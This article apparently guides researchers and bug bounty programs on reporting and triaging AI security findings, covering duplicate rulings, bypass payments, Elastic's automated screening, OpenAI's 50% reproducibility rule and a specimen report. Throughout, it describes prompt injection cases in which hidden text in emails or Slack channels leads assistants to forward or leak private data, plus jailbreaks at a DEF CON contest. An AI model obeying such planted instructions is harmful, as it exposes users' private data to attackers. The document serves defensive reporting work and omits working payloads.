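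Google may well have known about these flaws before the reports came in, since Rehberger had already described similar ones in public. But because the list appeared only after the reports, the researchers could not tell whether Google had known before launch or had learned of the flaws from their reports. Rehberger guesses that the release surprised Google's security team. If so, the earliest reports gave Google information it needed, but the researchers who sent them may have been paid nothing.

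A researcher who is told that an issue is "known" cannot open the company's internal ticket to check. The ticket might describe the same attack, or it might note only that the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection. Pohekar explains that even after a platform approves a report, the program can still close it if its own analysis finds a shared root cause. Companies can fairly reply that they cannot pay everyone who finds a defect while engineers are repairing it, and that an open ticket may contain details that would help attackers. That reply is weaker when the company has no repair under way. A company that keeps a general weakness on file for years can turn away reports without paying for them, and has less reason to fix it.

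### Remedies

Publishing known issues helps most when the program does it before researchers start work. Each entry should give the date, where the attack gets in, what it makes the system do and the planned fix. "Calendar text can make the assistant forward mail; approval step planned for March" warns researchers off one attack without supplying a payload. An entry as broad as "Data theft through prompt injection" could exclude almost anything. Even a careful entry shows attackers where to look, so a program may prefer to keep the most dangerous issues private. Anderson suggests giving the platform's triagers a list of known flaws, or taking a widespread type of flaw out of scope temporarily while the developers fix it. Reports that arrived before the exclusion would still count as valid. Google could have applied that rule to the people who reported Antigravity's flaws before its list of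 known issues appeared.

When a program rules a report a duplicate, it should tell the researcher something about the earlier finding, as Salesforce does in general terms where it can. A date and one sentence on the missing control would often be enough. If the ticket is too sensitive to describe, someone on the platform's staff could inspect it and confirm the match. A company could still overstate what an old ticket covers, but it would have to commit to a claim that the researcher can test later. If the program says a planned repair will cover the report, the researcher can rerun the attack when the repair ships. If the attack still works, the program should reverse the ruling and pay as of the original date. This would suit Anthropic's Claude Code notice well, because Anthropic would owe nothing extra if its prediction was right.

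Mozilla has the most experience with splitting rewards. It dropped its "first reporter wins" policy in 2020 because people who ran automated tests on new versions of Firefox could lose a bounty to someone who reported the same bug a few hours earlier. *Firefox's Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) announced that everyone who reported the same bug within 72 hours would share the money. The window is now 48 hours, according to Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*. If one report is worth $3,000 and a better one $5,000, the two researchers split the $3,000, and the one who filed the better report gets an additional amount. A researcher gains little by asking a friend to file a copy, since the two would mostly be splitting the same money.

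Splitting would help after a launch like Antigravity's, when many people find the same flaw in the same week, but it doesn't help a researcher whose report matches an internal ticket. Mozilla generally pays nothing for those reports, but makes an exception if the internal work has stalled and the outside report enables the fix, for example by supplying a reliable test. This exception is valuable for AI findings because a report with 50 recorded trials may be the first evidence that lets engineers reproduce a weakness they had only suspected. However, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) cites a recent rise in duplicates and gives Mozilla's internal tools seven days to find a bug before an outsider can claim it. Researchers can at least plan around a fixed period more easily than around a claim of prior knowledge with no time limit.

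Paying for bypassed fixes gives companies a reason to repair the product properly. HackerOne's standards treat a bypass of a Resolved report as a new finding. In one of their examples, a company filters out an attack without fixing the underlying flaw, a researcher gets through with a different input, and the company pays the same bounty again. Some researchers interviewed by Akgul and colleagues mentioned repeat payments for breaking a patched bug as part of a program's value to them. Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800 for flaws in the version of Claude Code that runs on GitHub, plus $1,000 for bypasses. That was much less than a second full bounty, though the repairs went through several rounds and the original reports may still have been open.

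The bypass rule gives researchers a perverse reason to delay reports. The researcher with the rewording earns nothing by reporting it the day before the filter ships, but could earn a full bounty the day after if the new wording gets through. HackerOne forbids stockpiling bypasses and suggests a bonus for researchers who include them in the original report. That bonus has to be large enough to compete with the bounty they could earn by waiting.

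For a nondeterministic product, the program also has to decide what counts as a bypass. Suppose an attack worked in 12 of 50 trials before a filter was added and in 3 of 50 afterwards. If the filter had no effect, at least 12 of the 15 successes would fall in the earlier trials only about 1% of the time, so the filter almost certainly helped. But at a 6% success rate, an attacker who sends 20 emails still has about a 71% chance of getting at least one through. The filter was only a partial fix, so these remaining successes are not a bypass. The program should reopen the original report and credit the person who measured the remaining rate, perhaps with a bonus. A full second bounty makes more sense when a researcher defeats a control that was meant to stop the action every time, such as an approval step.

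## Getting the report to someone able to judge it

Even a program with fair rules for replays, duplicates and partial fixes can close a valid report because the triager misunderstood it. Surveys and interviews support ordinary causes, such as hurried reading and unclear reports, better than the common complaint that triagers know too little about machine learning. That complaint is plausible, but the direct evidence for it consists of a few individual cases.

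### Four readers in turn

Four kinds of reader may review an AI finding before anyone fixes it. Companies divide this work differently. The last column of the table is partly an inference from each reader's job.

| Reader | Can see | Can decide | Probably lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | The report's text, the program's rules, often past reports | Whether to forward the report, ask for more, or reject it | Anything that appears only in a screenshot or video |
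| The platform's triager | The attachments too, and the product as a customer sees it | Whether the report is valid enough to pass on | The product's design and logs, and often ML training |
| The program's security staff | Internal tickets, logs and source code | The final ruling, the severity and the payment | Knowledge of how the model tends to fail |
| The team that owns the model | The model's instructions, filters and test results | Whether and how to change the model or the feature | Practice in thinking like an attacker |

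ML knowledge is probably scarcest at the platform, where triagers handle reports about every kind of software. The people who know the most about the model read reports last, so they never see one that someone closed earlier. They can also misjudge a finding, because a team used to reducing average error rates may treat an attack as one more wrong answer.

### How Elastic screens reports

Elastic has published an unusually full description of its automated screening. Only reports that HackerOne's software forwards for validation reach Elastic's own system. There, Anthropic's Claude works through eight stages:

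1. Summarize what the researcher claims.
2. Judge whether it is a security flaw or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. Judge whether a realistic attacker would gain anything.
4. Check that Elastic still maintains the affected product and version.
5. Score the severity.
6. Decide whether a machine could reproduce the flaw.
7. Recommend a replay, acceptance without one, rejection, or a request for more information.
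8. Look for bias in the analysis, such as wording copied from the researcher.

A separate AI review then scores the severity before it receives the first analysis. If the two assessments differ fundamentally, the report goes straight to a security engineer. Otherwise, the system replays the attack when the analysis calls for it, and posts its findings as an internal comment. A person makes the final decision on every report.

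The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report. A replay adds $0.80 to $4.90, but only about 30% of reports get one, so the average cost per report should fall between $0.74 and $2.62. This fits Elastic's figure of roughly $2. At that price, screening the 1,390 reports from early 2026 would cost about $2,800, not counting the engineers' time for the final decisions.

In Elastic's test on 764 old reports, the system's decisions matched the human ones 85% of the time. On a sample of 300, five rounds of corrections raised the match rate from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision presumably means the share of reports the system accepted that humans had also accepted.

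These figures don't show how many valid reports the system rejects, which matters more to a researcher. Suppose 30 of every 100 reports in the sample were valid. The system could match both percentages by accepting 26 of them and 12 invalid ones, which would miss 4 of the 30 valid reports. If only 20 were valid, it could match them by accepting 8 valid reports and 4 invalid ones, which would miss 12 of the 20.

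A system tuned to match past decisions may also misjudge new kinds of flaw. Elastic found that giving the system humans' past acceptance rate for each category of report improved accuracy more than any other change. If a company's triagers used to close prompt injection reports by mistake, a system given those rates would be more inclined to close them too. Elastic's tests provide little evidence about this risk, because most of its rules concern conventional software.

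Automated readers may also mistake an honest report about prompt injection for an attack. Elastic considers instructions hidden in a report the most likely attack on its system, but a report about prompt injection has to include such instructions. A researcher can reduce the confusion by describing the attack in plain words in the body and putting the exact text in a clearly labeled attachment.

### Do triagers lack ML expertise?

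Three studies of bug bounties bear on the complaint, but none of them measured anyone's knowledge of ML.

Before chatbots became widespread, Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 bounty researchers in addition to running the surveys described earlier. Sixteen recalled disagreeing with a program's evaluation, and eight said program managers made mistakes because they misunderstood reports. Four interviewees blamed weak technical understanding and two blamed careless reading. Six said that researchers' own reports were sometimes unclear. Survey participants rated triage by the platform as the least useful of 13 platform features, though five interviewees praised platform triagers, partly because they specialize in dealing with researchers.

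After an initial survey of open-source maintainers, Ayala and colleagues asked 90 to rate the benefits and difficulties of judging reports, and interviewed 17. Of the 90, 62 had no security background. One interviewee had so much trouble fixing a reported flaw that he limited what the product could do instead. Yet the maintainers rated gaps in their security knowledge near the bottom of 12 difficulties, far below researchers' focus on money and the pressure to review quickly. People may underrate this problem because they cannot easily see what they don't know. The feature maintainers most wanted from platforms was a way to ask security experts or other maintainers for a review.

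Zheng and colleagues found the link between reputation and rulings by comparing 259 pairs of similar reports. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal reputation scores. The team also trained a language model to predict rulings. Among the reports the model classified as invalid, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from researchers with above-median reputations, but only 31% of those from other researchers.

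The gap is large, but favoritism may not explain all of it. The scores came from researchers' public profiles, so they may include points earned after the ruling, or from it. The trained model used only text, so it could not account for the better videos that experienced researchers may have attached. The two reports in the team's example concerned different companies' websites, where the same weakness may not matter equally. Still, a newcomer with an unusual AI finding should expect a reviewer to give it less benefit of the doubt.

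A contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 had judges who knew ML. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. The judges included specialists in language models, AI safety, computer security and law, and they paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

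Disputes arose even with expert judges. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because a report gave one example of a known weakness instead of showing that the model failed systematically. One security engineer kept submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel refused them. The panel then introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. It received so many jailbreaks that it stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer learned to demonstrate broader failures and left with $2,350.

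The contest showed one benefit of having the model's owners help review reports. While doing so, they discovered that OLMo's safety filter was connected more permissively than they expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, it instructed the model to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. A platform's triager would probably have seen only another jailbreak. The judges also needed help from outside ML, for instance to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous. They suggested that an organization unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

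In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported to Slack, the workplace messaging company, that an attacker could post instructions in a public channel and get Slack's AI assistant to help leak data from a private one. According to PromptArmor's published timeline, Slack found the evidence insufficient and explained that all members can search public channels by design, which did not address the leak of private data. Whoever reviewed the report may not have understood prompt injection, or the demonstration may not have made the private data obvious. PromptArmor published the finding, and Slack then announced a patch.

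More recent cases have the same limitation. Anthropic reversed its decision on Rehberger's data theft report and GitHub reopened Guan's, but neither company has explained what the first triager knew about ML. Someone could test the complaint by giving the same set of real and false AI findings to triagers with and without ML training. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that some triagers misread AI findings, for reasons outsiders can seldom identify.

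### Apple, GitHub and Google restrict their programs

Reviewers also have less time for each report. Elastic received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and it attributes the rise to AI tools that make reports easy to write. Three large companies restricted their programs in 2026.

| Company | Start | Change | Remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | June 2026 | A cap on each researcher's open reports, with a 30-day cooling-off period | Ask for a higher limit |
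| GitHub | July 27, 2026 | A fixed $10,000 for critical flaws in the public program, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more | An invitation-only tier that pays at least $30,000 |
| Google | October 1, 2026 | No new reports of product flaws in the bounty for its open-source software | Google's other programs, where they apply |

Apple confirmed its cap on security bug reports to the Financial Times, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Apple has not disclosed how many reports it allows. The cap stopped Bynario, a seven-person startup, from submitting more reports after it had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS flaws in three weeks. Bynario had sent Apple only five reports that year when it reached the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty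 Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). One of the flaws it could not report might have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story.

A cap on open reports can delay a productive researcher for years. If the limit were five and each report stayed open for 90 days, the period within which Apple says it resolves most reports, the researcher could file about 20 a year. Reporting 50 flaws would then take two and a half years. Apple says researchers can easily get the limit raised.

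Apple can also stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions, including flaws "discovered by AI without proper validation". It may permanently remove anyone with more than two such pauses. During a pause, it still accepts reports with certain kinds of proof, such as a "target flag", a value the attacker captures from inside the system to show what level of access they gained. The secret phrase described earlier serves the same purpose for an assistant that leaks mail.

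GitHub raised its standards in the spring, telling researchers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting and promising faster replies to those who already did good work. In July, GitHub (2026) said that its queue was still growing and that it wanted to reduce "noise". Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, linked the restructuring to AI-written submissions. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), public payments fell by at least half at every severity level.

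Google's freeze went furthest. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the freeze covers software such as the Go programming language, and that Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

None of these changes is specific to AI findings, and Bynario, the only reporter documented as harmed by them, was reporting flaws in ordinary software, so their effect on AI findings has to be inferred. A disputed AI finding can stay open for a long time, as the HashJack report to Perplexity did, and under a cap it would take up a place the whole time. An attack that works in 24% of trials may not look like a "working" demonstration to someone who tries it twice. The evidence also tends to include long model-written passages, so a hurried reader could think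 AI wrote the whole report.

A researcher who specializes in AI findings may have trouble entering GitHub's invitation-only tier if programs have closed many of those reports as Informative. But fewer worthless reports would leave reviewers more time for difficult ones. The companies have published too little to show which effect is larger.

### Writing for a reader without ML training

The first few sentences should let a triager who has never studied language models see what went wrong. They should begin with the security boundary and leave the technique for later. The following paragraph about the email assistant is accurate in most respects but badly suited to its first reader:

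> We used indirect prompt injection to make the assistant use tools without authorization. We placed instructions in an untrusted source that the assistant reads, and it followed them over the instructions that should take priority. The attack succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts. The model is therefore not robustly aligned, and we rate this issue critical.

A triager would have to know that "ASR" means attack success rate and that "tool use" means forwarding mail. The paragraph also blames the model's training, which invites the reply that model behavior is out of scope. It never mentions a victim. A better version would be:

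> Anyone who can email a user can make the assistant send that user's private mail to a stranger. The user only has to ask for a summary of the inbox, and the assistant forwards the mail without asking for approval. This happened in 12 of 50 trials on a paid test account, so one failed attempt does not disprove it. This report is about the missing approval, not the wording of the assistant's answers.

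The last sentence helps the triager send the report to the right team. The rewrite also drops the word "critical". Elastic found that in over 30% of analyses, early versions of its system adopted the researcher's language without checking it. It considers this the main source of wrong rulings by both people and AI. An inflated rating might therefore sometimes succeed, but reviewers are learning to look for it. Eleven of the 17 maintainers Ayala and colleagues interviewed had received reports that overstated the severity.

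Based on Elastic's screening questions, the next paragraph of the report can address whether the attacker already has equivalent access and whether the attack needs an unusual setting. For the email assistant, an outsider has no other way to read the inbox. The researcher should also say whether the assistant can forward mail by default.

Technical details belong further down the report, where the model's owners can find them. The program may have its own form for these details. Apple asks researchers to avoid lengthy descriptions generated by AI tools, which is good advice for other programs too. Before filing, the researcher can show the opening to someone who doesn't work on AI and ask who is harmed and how, since a triager may not be able to answer if that person can't.

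### After a bad ruling

If the closure still looks wrong after a careful reading of the program's rules, the researcher should start with new evidence. New evidence got Perplexity to reopen the HashJack report. The reply should be short and complete, since repeated appeals are risky. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* let it expel a researcher who keeps reopening cases after the final decision on an award.

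A researcher has three weeks to ask Apple to reassess a reward, and only on the ground that Apple missed information already in the report. Apple ignores information that arrives after it has resolved the issue, with an exception for complete chains of attacks. Anything important should therefore go into the report while it is open.

If the triager seems to have misunderstood the finding, the researcher can ask for a specialist. A narrow question is more likely to reach one than a complaint about the triager's competence. The researcher might ask, "Could the team that owns mail forwarding confirm whether the assistant is supposed to get the user's approval first?" An engineer can answer this without studying the whole report. The program may refuse, but a polite request has little downside apart from the time it takes.

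If the program uses a platform, the researcher can next ask the platform to mediate. A mediator can explain a finding to the program but generally can't overturn its final assessment. Of the researchers Akgul and colleagues interviewed, eight described mediation negatively and five positively. Those who liked it said it cleared up technical misunderstandings. Four of the critics thought platforms favored the companies that pay them, and one complained of getting a reply every two weeks with no sign of progress. Mediation is therefore a better remedy for a misread report than for a disagreement about scope. Apple accepts reports through its own website, so platform mediation isn't available for them.

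A researcher can also go to an outside coordinator, an organization that passes vulnerability reports to the affected companies and helps them agree on a response. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that AI researchers knew less about such coordinators than software security experts did. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's system and allows anonymous ones. Its form has 13 required fields, while Anthropic's has 5.

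Coordinators are most useful when one weakness affects several products, as HashJack did. Without one, the researcher has to contact each company, because companies that receive a report rarely pass it on to others by default. But a coordinator can't award a bounty, and the researcher should check whether the program's confidentiality rules allow outside contact. CERT/CC's default has also long been to publish 45 days after the first report, so a researcher who contacts it may lose some control over timing.

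### Whether to publish

Publication can warn users and bring a report to someone senior, but it is the hardest step to undo. Apple pays nothing for a flaw that becomes public before a fix is available. On HackerOne, researchers who publish without a program's required consent also risk losing access to the platform.

Publishing against a program's rules may also have legal consequences. Many programs offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules, and a researcher who publishes against those rules could lose that protection. Sixteen of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed considered bounties without a safe harbor risky, and eight recalled legal action against researchers.

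The case for publishing is strongest when users can protect themselves, for example by turning off an assistant's access to their mail. It is weaker when only the company can stop the attack, because an early article then helps attackers more than users. A company that has called the behavior intended has less reason to object, though its confidentiality rules may still apply. Before publishing, the researcher should send the company a draft and a publication date. The article should describe the effect and the protective steps, leave out the working text of the attack, and quote the company's reason for closing the report so that readers can judge the disagreement.

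Companies have reversed several decisions after publicity, including Anthropic's on Rehberger's report and Slack's on PromptArmor's. These cases show that closures can be wrong, but not how often. Ten public reversals would be half of 20 closed AI reports but only 0.5% of 2,000, and neither figure would include mistakes that researchers accepted quietly. A company may also reverse a defensible ruling just to end bad publicity. To estimate its error rate, a program could ask specialists to judge a random sample of its closed AI findings again, without telling them the original rulings.

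## What programs now require in a report

A researcher can avoid some disputes by meeting a program's written requirements before filing, but most AI companies have written none for AI findings. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for rules on reporting flaws, and found policies for 168 companies. The other 96 (36%) had no visible way to report any security flaw. Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

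Those 48 were most willing to accept flaws they described by their effect. Unauthorized access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucinations in 1 of 7. Five companies gave poor reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI findings. Meta, for instance, ruled out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". More companies excluded findings because they lacked impact (eight) or were expected behavior (seven).

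Another 115 companies accept reports but have no rules about AI. Of these, 49 use a platform whose report form may still list AI categories, because HackerOne and Bugcrowd have both added OWASP's list of language model risks to their menus. A researcher who finds "prompt injection" in the menu still can't tell whether the program accepts such reports, and should ask before running 50 trials.

The study covers companies' written policies, which may differ from how their triagers decide. It follows policy changes only to August 2025, before Google opened its AI program and OpenAI opened its safety program.

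### Current rules at four companies

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reported further conditions. The main Microsoft entry below comes from Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, and the other comes from the company's rules for a hacking event. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's program in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, and SecurityWeek described its scope.

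| Program and date | Evidence | Reproducibility | Identifiers and version | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 25, 2026 | Material harm, a clear remedy, and victims that are the researcher's own test accounts | At least 50% for third-party prompt injection, "consistently" in general | None in the announcement | The safety and security teams may pass reports to each other |
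| Microsoft Copilot, revised October 20, 2026 | Attack vector and security impact | On the latest, fully patched version | Conversation ID | Content issues go through the same portal, marked "AI derived harm" |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, event from February 17 to March 18, 2026 | Detailed description, including the expected behavior | On the latest, fully patched version | Conversation ID, in the report and in product feedback | Microsoft forwards reports to the right program |
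| Anthropic, May 7, 2026 | A working proof of concept that the researcher has validated | Steps detailed enough to reproduce the issue, with no minimum rate | HackerOne email alias and a header naming the researcher | Model safety issues go to a separate email address |
| Google AI program, October 2025 | An effect such as stolen data or a changed account | No minimum rate in the launch coverage | Free-text details | Content issues go to in-product feedback |

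Google's main change was to combine its reward tables for abuse and security and have one panel review both, which addresses reports that fall between two programs. Google gave a related reason, acknowledging that the old scope was unclear and saying that researchers' feedback had shaped the program. Its later freeze on product reports, also covered in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), applies to its open-source program.

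Anthropic's program closed Rehberger's data theft report because a triager considered it a model safety issue. OpenAI's rerouting rule deals with this failure, because a triager who made the same judgment there could send the report to the safety team instead of closing it. This is consistent with OpenAI's statements that it reroutes reports according to "scope and ownership" and that it created the safety program for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities.

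The announcement doesn't cover what happens to a report after the transfer, including whether it keeps its original date, which matters if someone else reports the same flaw, and whether the 50% rule applies if the report began in the security program. Pay may also depend on which program receives the report. The safety program launched with a top reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's bug bounty began offering up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in November 2026.

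### What OpenAI's 50% rule covers

In its announcement, OpenAI requires third-party prompt injection to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The rule covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's browser, and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's data. The attack on the email assistant is this kind of finding.

The announcement sets no percentage for the program's other categories, such as agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. ITPro makes the 50% rule look broader than it is by putting it after a list of several risks. ITPro also reports that all issues must be "consistently reproducible". An attack that fails half the time would not normally count as consistent, so 50% is presumably how OpenAI defines the word for prompt injection.

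OpenAI does not say how many trials it wants. The table shows how much the number matters, assuming the program accepts any attack that succeeds in at least half of the trials.

| True success rate | Accepted after 2 trials | After 10 trials | After 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 42% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 57% |
| 60% | 84% | 83% | 90% |

An attack that falls far short of the rule passes 42% of the time with two trials, but almost never with 30. Nine out of ten attacks with a 60% success rate pass with 30 trials, so 30 is a reasonable minimum. At six minutes each, though, they take three hours, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the researcher or the triager has to run them. If OpenAI relies on the researcher's count, it has to trust it, and if it relies on the triager's, the result may depend on a difference between their accounts.

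The rule also doesn't specify which version of the product the attack must work on. An attack might succeed 60% of the time when the researcher files the report, but only 20% of the time a week later, after the company adds a new filter. The researcher and the triager would then disagree about whether the finding meets the rule, because they tested different versions.

What counts as one trial is also unsettled. If a single email works 24% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends three has a 56% chance of at least one success. A researcher could define a trial as three emails followed by three requests for a summary, and the same weakness would probably pass. That definition may be fair, because real attackers do send several emails, but the program needs to decide in advance whether a trial is a single email or a campaign of several.

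### The case for a threshold, and against this one

OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for the 50% figure, but the figure is most plausibly meant to address failed replays, in which a triager repeats the attack and it doesn't work. If an attack works half the time, five replays take half an hour and give the triager a 97% chance of seeing it. At an 8% success rate, the triager would need 36 replays for a 95% chance, which would take more than three and a half hours for one report.

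A threshold also filters out prompts that worked by luck. If a researcher tries 100 different prompts, each with a 1% chance of causing some bad effect, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work, and the researcher can record a video of it. The video would be genuine, but that prompt would be no more reliable than the other 99. A 50% threshold removes these reports, and researchers can check whether a finding meets it before they file.

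The case against the rule is that attackers don't have to succeed on the first attempt. At an 8% success rate, an attacker who tries 25 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Attempts often aren't independent, and CAISI measured much smaller gains from retrying than this calculation predicts, but an attacker still loses very little when an email fails.

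tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* makes this argument with a much larger number. It imagines an agent that makes a million tool calls a day and can send money, and calculates that an injection with an 8% success rate would cause 80,000 unauthorized transfers a day. The multiplication is right, but it assumes that every one of the million calls carries an attack. If one call in 1,000 did, there would be 80 transfers a day. If one in 100,000 did, there would be fewer than one. Eighty stolen payments a day would still be a serious problem, so the example supports the weaker claim that reach matters as much as the success rate. It doesn't show that an 8% finding is usually a disaster.

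The essay proposes that researchers document the prompt, the model version and configuration, the success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a transcript of one full success. Most of this is sensible, although an outsider testing a consumer product often can't see its temperature setting or system prompt. Twenty attempts are also too few for the attacks the proposal is meant to cover, because an attack that works 8% of the time would fail all 20 about 19% of the time.

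tianpan.co also suggests paying in proportion to the success rate. This would remove the sudden drop at 50%, but it would make triage more expensive. A triager needs only one success to confirm that an attack is real. To measure a 24% rate to within ten percentage points either way, the triager would need about 70 trials, or seven hours.

OpenAI's single threshold is a defensible way to limit spending on triage. Its larger weakness is that it doesn't account for harm, so it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that adds an unwanted calendar entry 60% of the time qualifies, but one that leaks private mail 24% of the time does not. A program could lower the threshold as the harm rises, perhaps to 10% for leaked mail or unauthorized payments. It would then need 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack with a 10% success rate work at least once, which is reasonable for an automated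 test but not for a person.

As defenses improve, fewer attacks will reach a 50% success rate, so a program that keeps that threshold will exclude more findings and learn less about the weaknesses that remain.

### Identifiers and proof at Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft asks researchers to include the Copilot conversation's identifier under "Steps to reproduce" in their reports. They can get it by typing "/id" into the chat. Staff should be able to use the identifier to find the chat's log, which would help when a replay fails or a transcript has been doctored, though Microsoft says only that the information helps it assess reports quickly.

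The event rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot required researchers to click the thumbs-down button under the response and enter "MSRC report" (for Microsoft's security response center) with the identifier, in addition to filing the security report. Microsoft also asked how the researcher expected the system to behave. Because Microsoft might rule that the finding is "intended behavior," a good answer states what the assistant should do, for example summarize the inbox and send nothing.

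One identifier proves only one event, so a triager can't work out the success rate from it. A researcher who ran 50 trials should list all 50 identifiers, including those of the failures, so that staff can check the count as well as the best result.

Microsoft's latest-version requirement works better for software that customers install than for a service that Microsoft updates itself. Microsoft may update the service after a report is filed, so a finding that met the requirement when it was filed may no longer meet it when someone tests it.

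Since October 20, 2026, Microsoft has also judged reports as Complete or Not Complete. An incomplete Copilot report earns a tenth of the full reward, so one describing a critical information leak earns $1,200 instead of $12,000. Microsoft has introduced these labels across its bounty programs. SecurityWeek reported that in the program for the .NET software framework, the rating depended on whether the researcher supplied a fully functional exploit.

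An attack that works in a quarter of trials could fall on either side of that line. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* keeps the older definitions for reports filed before October 20. Under those, a good proof of concept had to "reproduce reliably within a reasonable period of time". That wording allowed retries, so a researcher could have supplied a script that repeated the email attack up to 11 times, which would have succeeded about 95% of the time and taken little more than an hour. A report with a single email and no script would probably have received the lowest of the old ratings. Microsoft said it graded reports because better information shortens the assessment of root cause, severity and impact. That reason concerns how long triage takes, and only indirectly the problem of findings that don't reproduce every time.

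Anthropic requires details that identify the researcher rather than the conversation. Researchers must open their test accounts with a HackerOne email alias and add their HackerOne name to a header, a line of information sent with each web request. Anthropic says this helps it investigate and confirm reports, a reason that applies directly to findings that don't reproduce every time. The header should let staff find the researcher's traffic in their logs, but it won't show which requests belong to the 12 successful trials, so the report still needs exact times.

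Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept, and says it may close as Not Applicable any "false-positive and/or theoretical reports" that come from scanners or AI. A researcher whose report is closed this way on HackerOne loses five points. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule, but the wording makes it fairly obvious that it is aimed at invented reports.

The AI rule applies to reports that are wrong or purely theoretical, so researchers may still use AI to find a flaw or draft the text. A log of dated trials is the best protection against a mistaken ruling because it shows that someone ran the attack and recorded the failures.

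### A common format: FLARE-AI

Each of these companies asks for different information, and a researcher whose attack affects three assistants has to fill in three forms. FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after surveying 12 existing systems, produces one report for several recipients. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

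The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Reports about abuse material leave the normal process, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and the reporter receives guidance on where to turn. Everyone else fills in between six and about 30 fields. The form then produces a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to chosen developers, databases and coordinators.

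The format could reduce how often findings are replayed in the wrong environment. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher reached it (website, API or another company's product), and the researcher's location. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

So far, the form has been tested only in sessions where security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They pointed out unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team fixed these problems. The sessions provide evidence about whether people can fill in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on triage speed and reporting rates to future research, and nobody yet knows whether it helps triagers reproduce more findings.

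Sending one report to many recipients can also break a program's rules. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw without its written permission, but lets them report similar flaws to other companies. Researchers should check the program's disclosure rules before selecting a public database or a competitor as a recipient in the form.

### A specimen report

The following report on the email assistant would meet most programs' requirements. The product details are invented, and the text of the attack belongs in an attachment.

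| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An email from a stranger can make the assistant forward a user's private mail |
| Harm | The user asks for a summary of the inbox. The assistant also sends a private message to the stranger, without asking for approval. |
| Boundary | Only the account's owner may decide who receives mail from it. |
| Expected behavior | The assistant summarizes the inbox and sends nothing. |
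| Product and settings | Web version 4.2, paid account, forwarding on by default, memory off |
| Accounts | The researcher owns both mailboxes. All messages contain invented data. |
| Steps | Restore the ten test messages. Deliver the attack email (attachment A). Open a new conversation, ask for a summary of the inbox, and wait five minutes. |
| Success | The private test message arrives at the outside mailbox within five minutes. |
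| Result | 12 successes in 50 trials (24%, 95% interval 14% to 37%), no void trials, November 9, 2026, 09:00 to 14:10 UTC |
| Comparison | 0 successes in 20 trials with the same email but no hidden instructions, November 10 |
| Earlier attempts | 14 other wordings, not included in the count |
| Evidence | Conversation ID, start time and result of all 70 trials (attachment B), and the 12 forwarded messages with full headers (attachment C) |
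| Suggested fix | Ask the user for approval before the assistant sends mail. |
| Not tested | Free accounts and the phone app |
| AI use | An AI tool edited the wording. The researcher ran and checked every trial. |
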